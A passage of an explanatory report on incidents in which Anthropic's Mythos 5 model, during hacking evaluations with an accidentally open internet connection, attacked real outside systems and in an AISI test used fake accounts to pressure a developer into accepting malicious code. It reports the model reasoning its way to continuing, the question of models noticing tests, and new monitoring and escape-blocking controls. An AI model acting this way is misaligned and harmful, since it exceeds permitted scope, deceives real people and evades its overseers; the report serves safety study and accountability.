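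Other copies of Mythos 5 looked at the same evidence without the preceding task and judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, compared with 1 percent for the model doing the task. Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned towards conclusions that let it continue and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal other than the exercise.

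The harm depended on the faulty set-up, because Claude could not have reached anyone from a closed network. But the set-up alone doesn't explain why one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on. The model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

#### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. This supports Russell's doubt about effectiveness, because the testers had missed a situation their own tests were creating.

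Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them to accept that some tasks were impossible. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests. This was a faint warning, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now considers the choice a mistake.

When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic credits changes in training for at least some of the improvement.

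AISI disagreed about the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations were divided over whether newer models had learned to behave better or had become better at noticing a test. If AISI's explanation is right, 30 percent may underestimate what the models would do in reality. The disagreement shows the value of an outside tester that runs its own experiments.

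AISI had reported an incident of its own on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. A test isn't safe just because an independent body runs it. In a first scan of its own evaluations that month, METR (2026) found no evidence that any AI agent had hacked an outsider.

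### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It restarted the internal ones fairly soon, after adding new protections. Outside partners had to adopt new practices first, and they were testing again by the end of August.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since April it had been strengthening security across the company, and had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside firms.

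It now asks everyone who tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Make sure that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not attack, in the form of an order. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because it still applies if the connection is open.
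- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic follows the same practices. It also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Tests on the old transcripts suggested that its new live monitors would reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. This is encouraging, but the designers knew what to look for, and the next failure may be different.

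In October the company also restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. This makes accidents less likely but the evaluations less realistic, since an attacker's model would have internet access.

Anthropic has also added tests for the behaviour. In one, the challenge is deliberately faulty and Claude can solve it only by going outside the permitted area, so the right response is to give up.

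### Who was responsible?

Anthropic has disclosed which company did what, but little about what each of its own teams did. Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic wrote the prompts. Both companies failed to notice the open connection. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible approach, but outsiders can't tell from it who had the job of checking.

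Anthropic has not said whether the Frontier Red Team ran the four evaluations, approved Irregular's set-up or was supposed to read the transcripts. Anthropic included all of the team's transcripts in its second search, but it deliberately made that search wide, so their inclusion is weak evidence that the team was involved in the faulty tests. The Alignment teams took on the question of why Claude had behaved as it did.

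The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated the cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. It had reported breaches at three AI companies that involved the same vendor, Irregular. When several companies buy tests from one firm, a single mistake can affect all of them, though the firm can also fix it for all of them. Irregular was running its own investigation.

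Prosecutors may eventually provide another check. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint would oblige prosecutors to investigate. He thought they would have to bring charges if an offence was plausible. It is much less certain how courts would apply laws written for human hackers to a company whose model treated the situation as an exercise.

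METR's investigation of the four incidents is the main outside check so far. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

The November findings about the speed of Anthropic's research came from a different project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. As of late November 2026, METR does not appear to have published its conclusions about the break-ins. Until it does, nearly everything the public knows about the four incidents comes from Anthropic.
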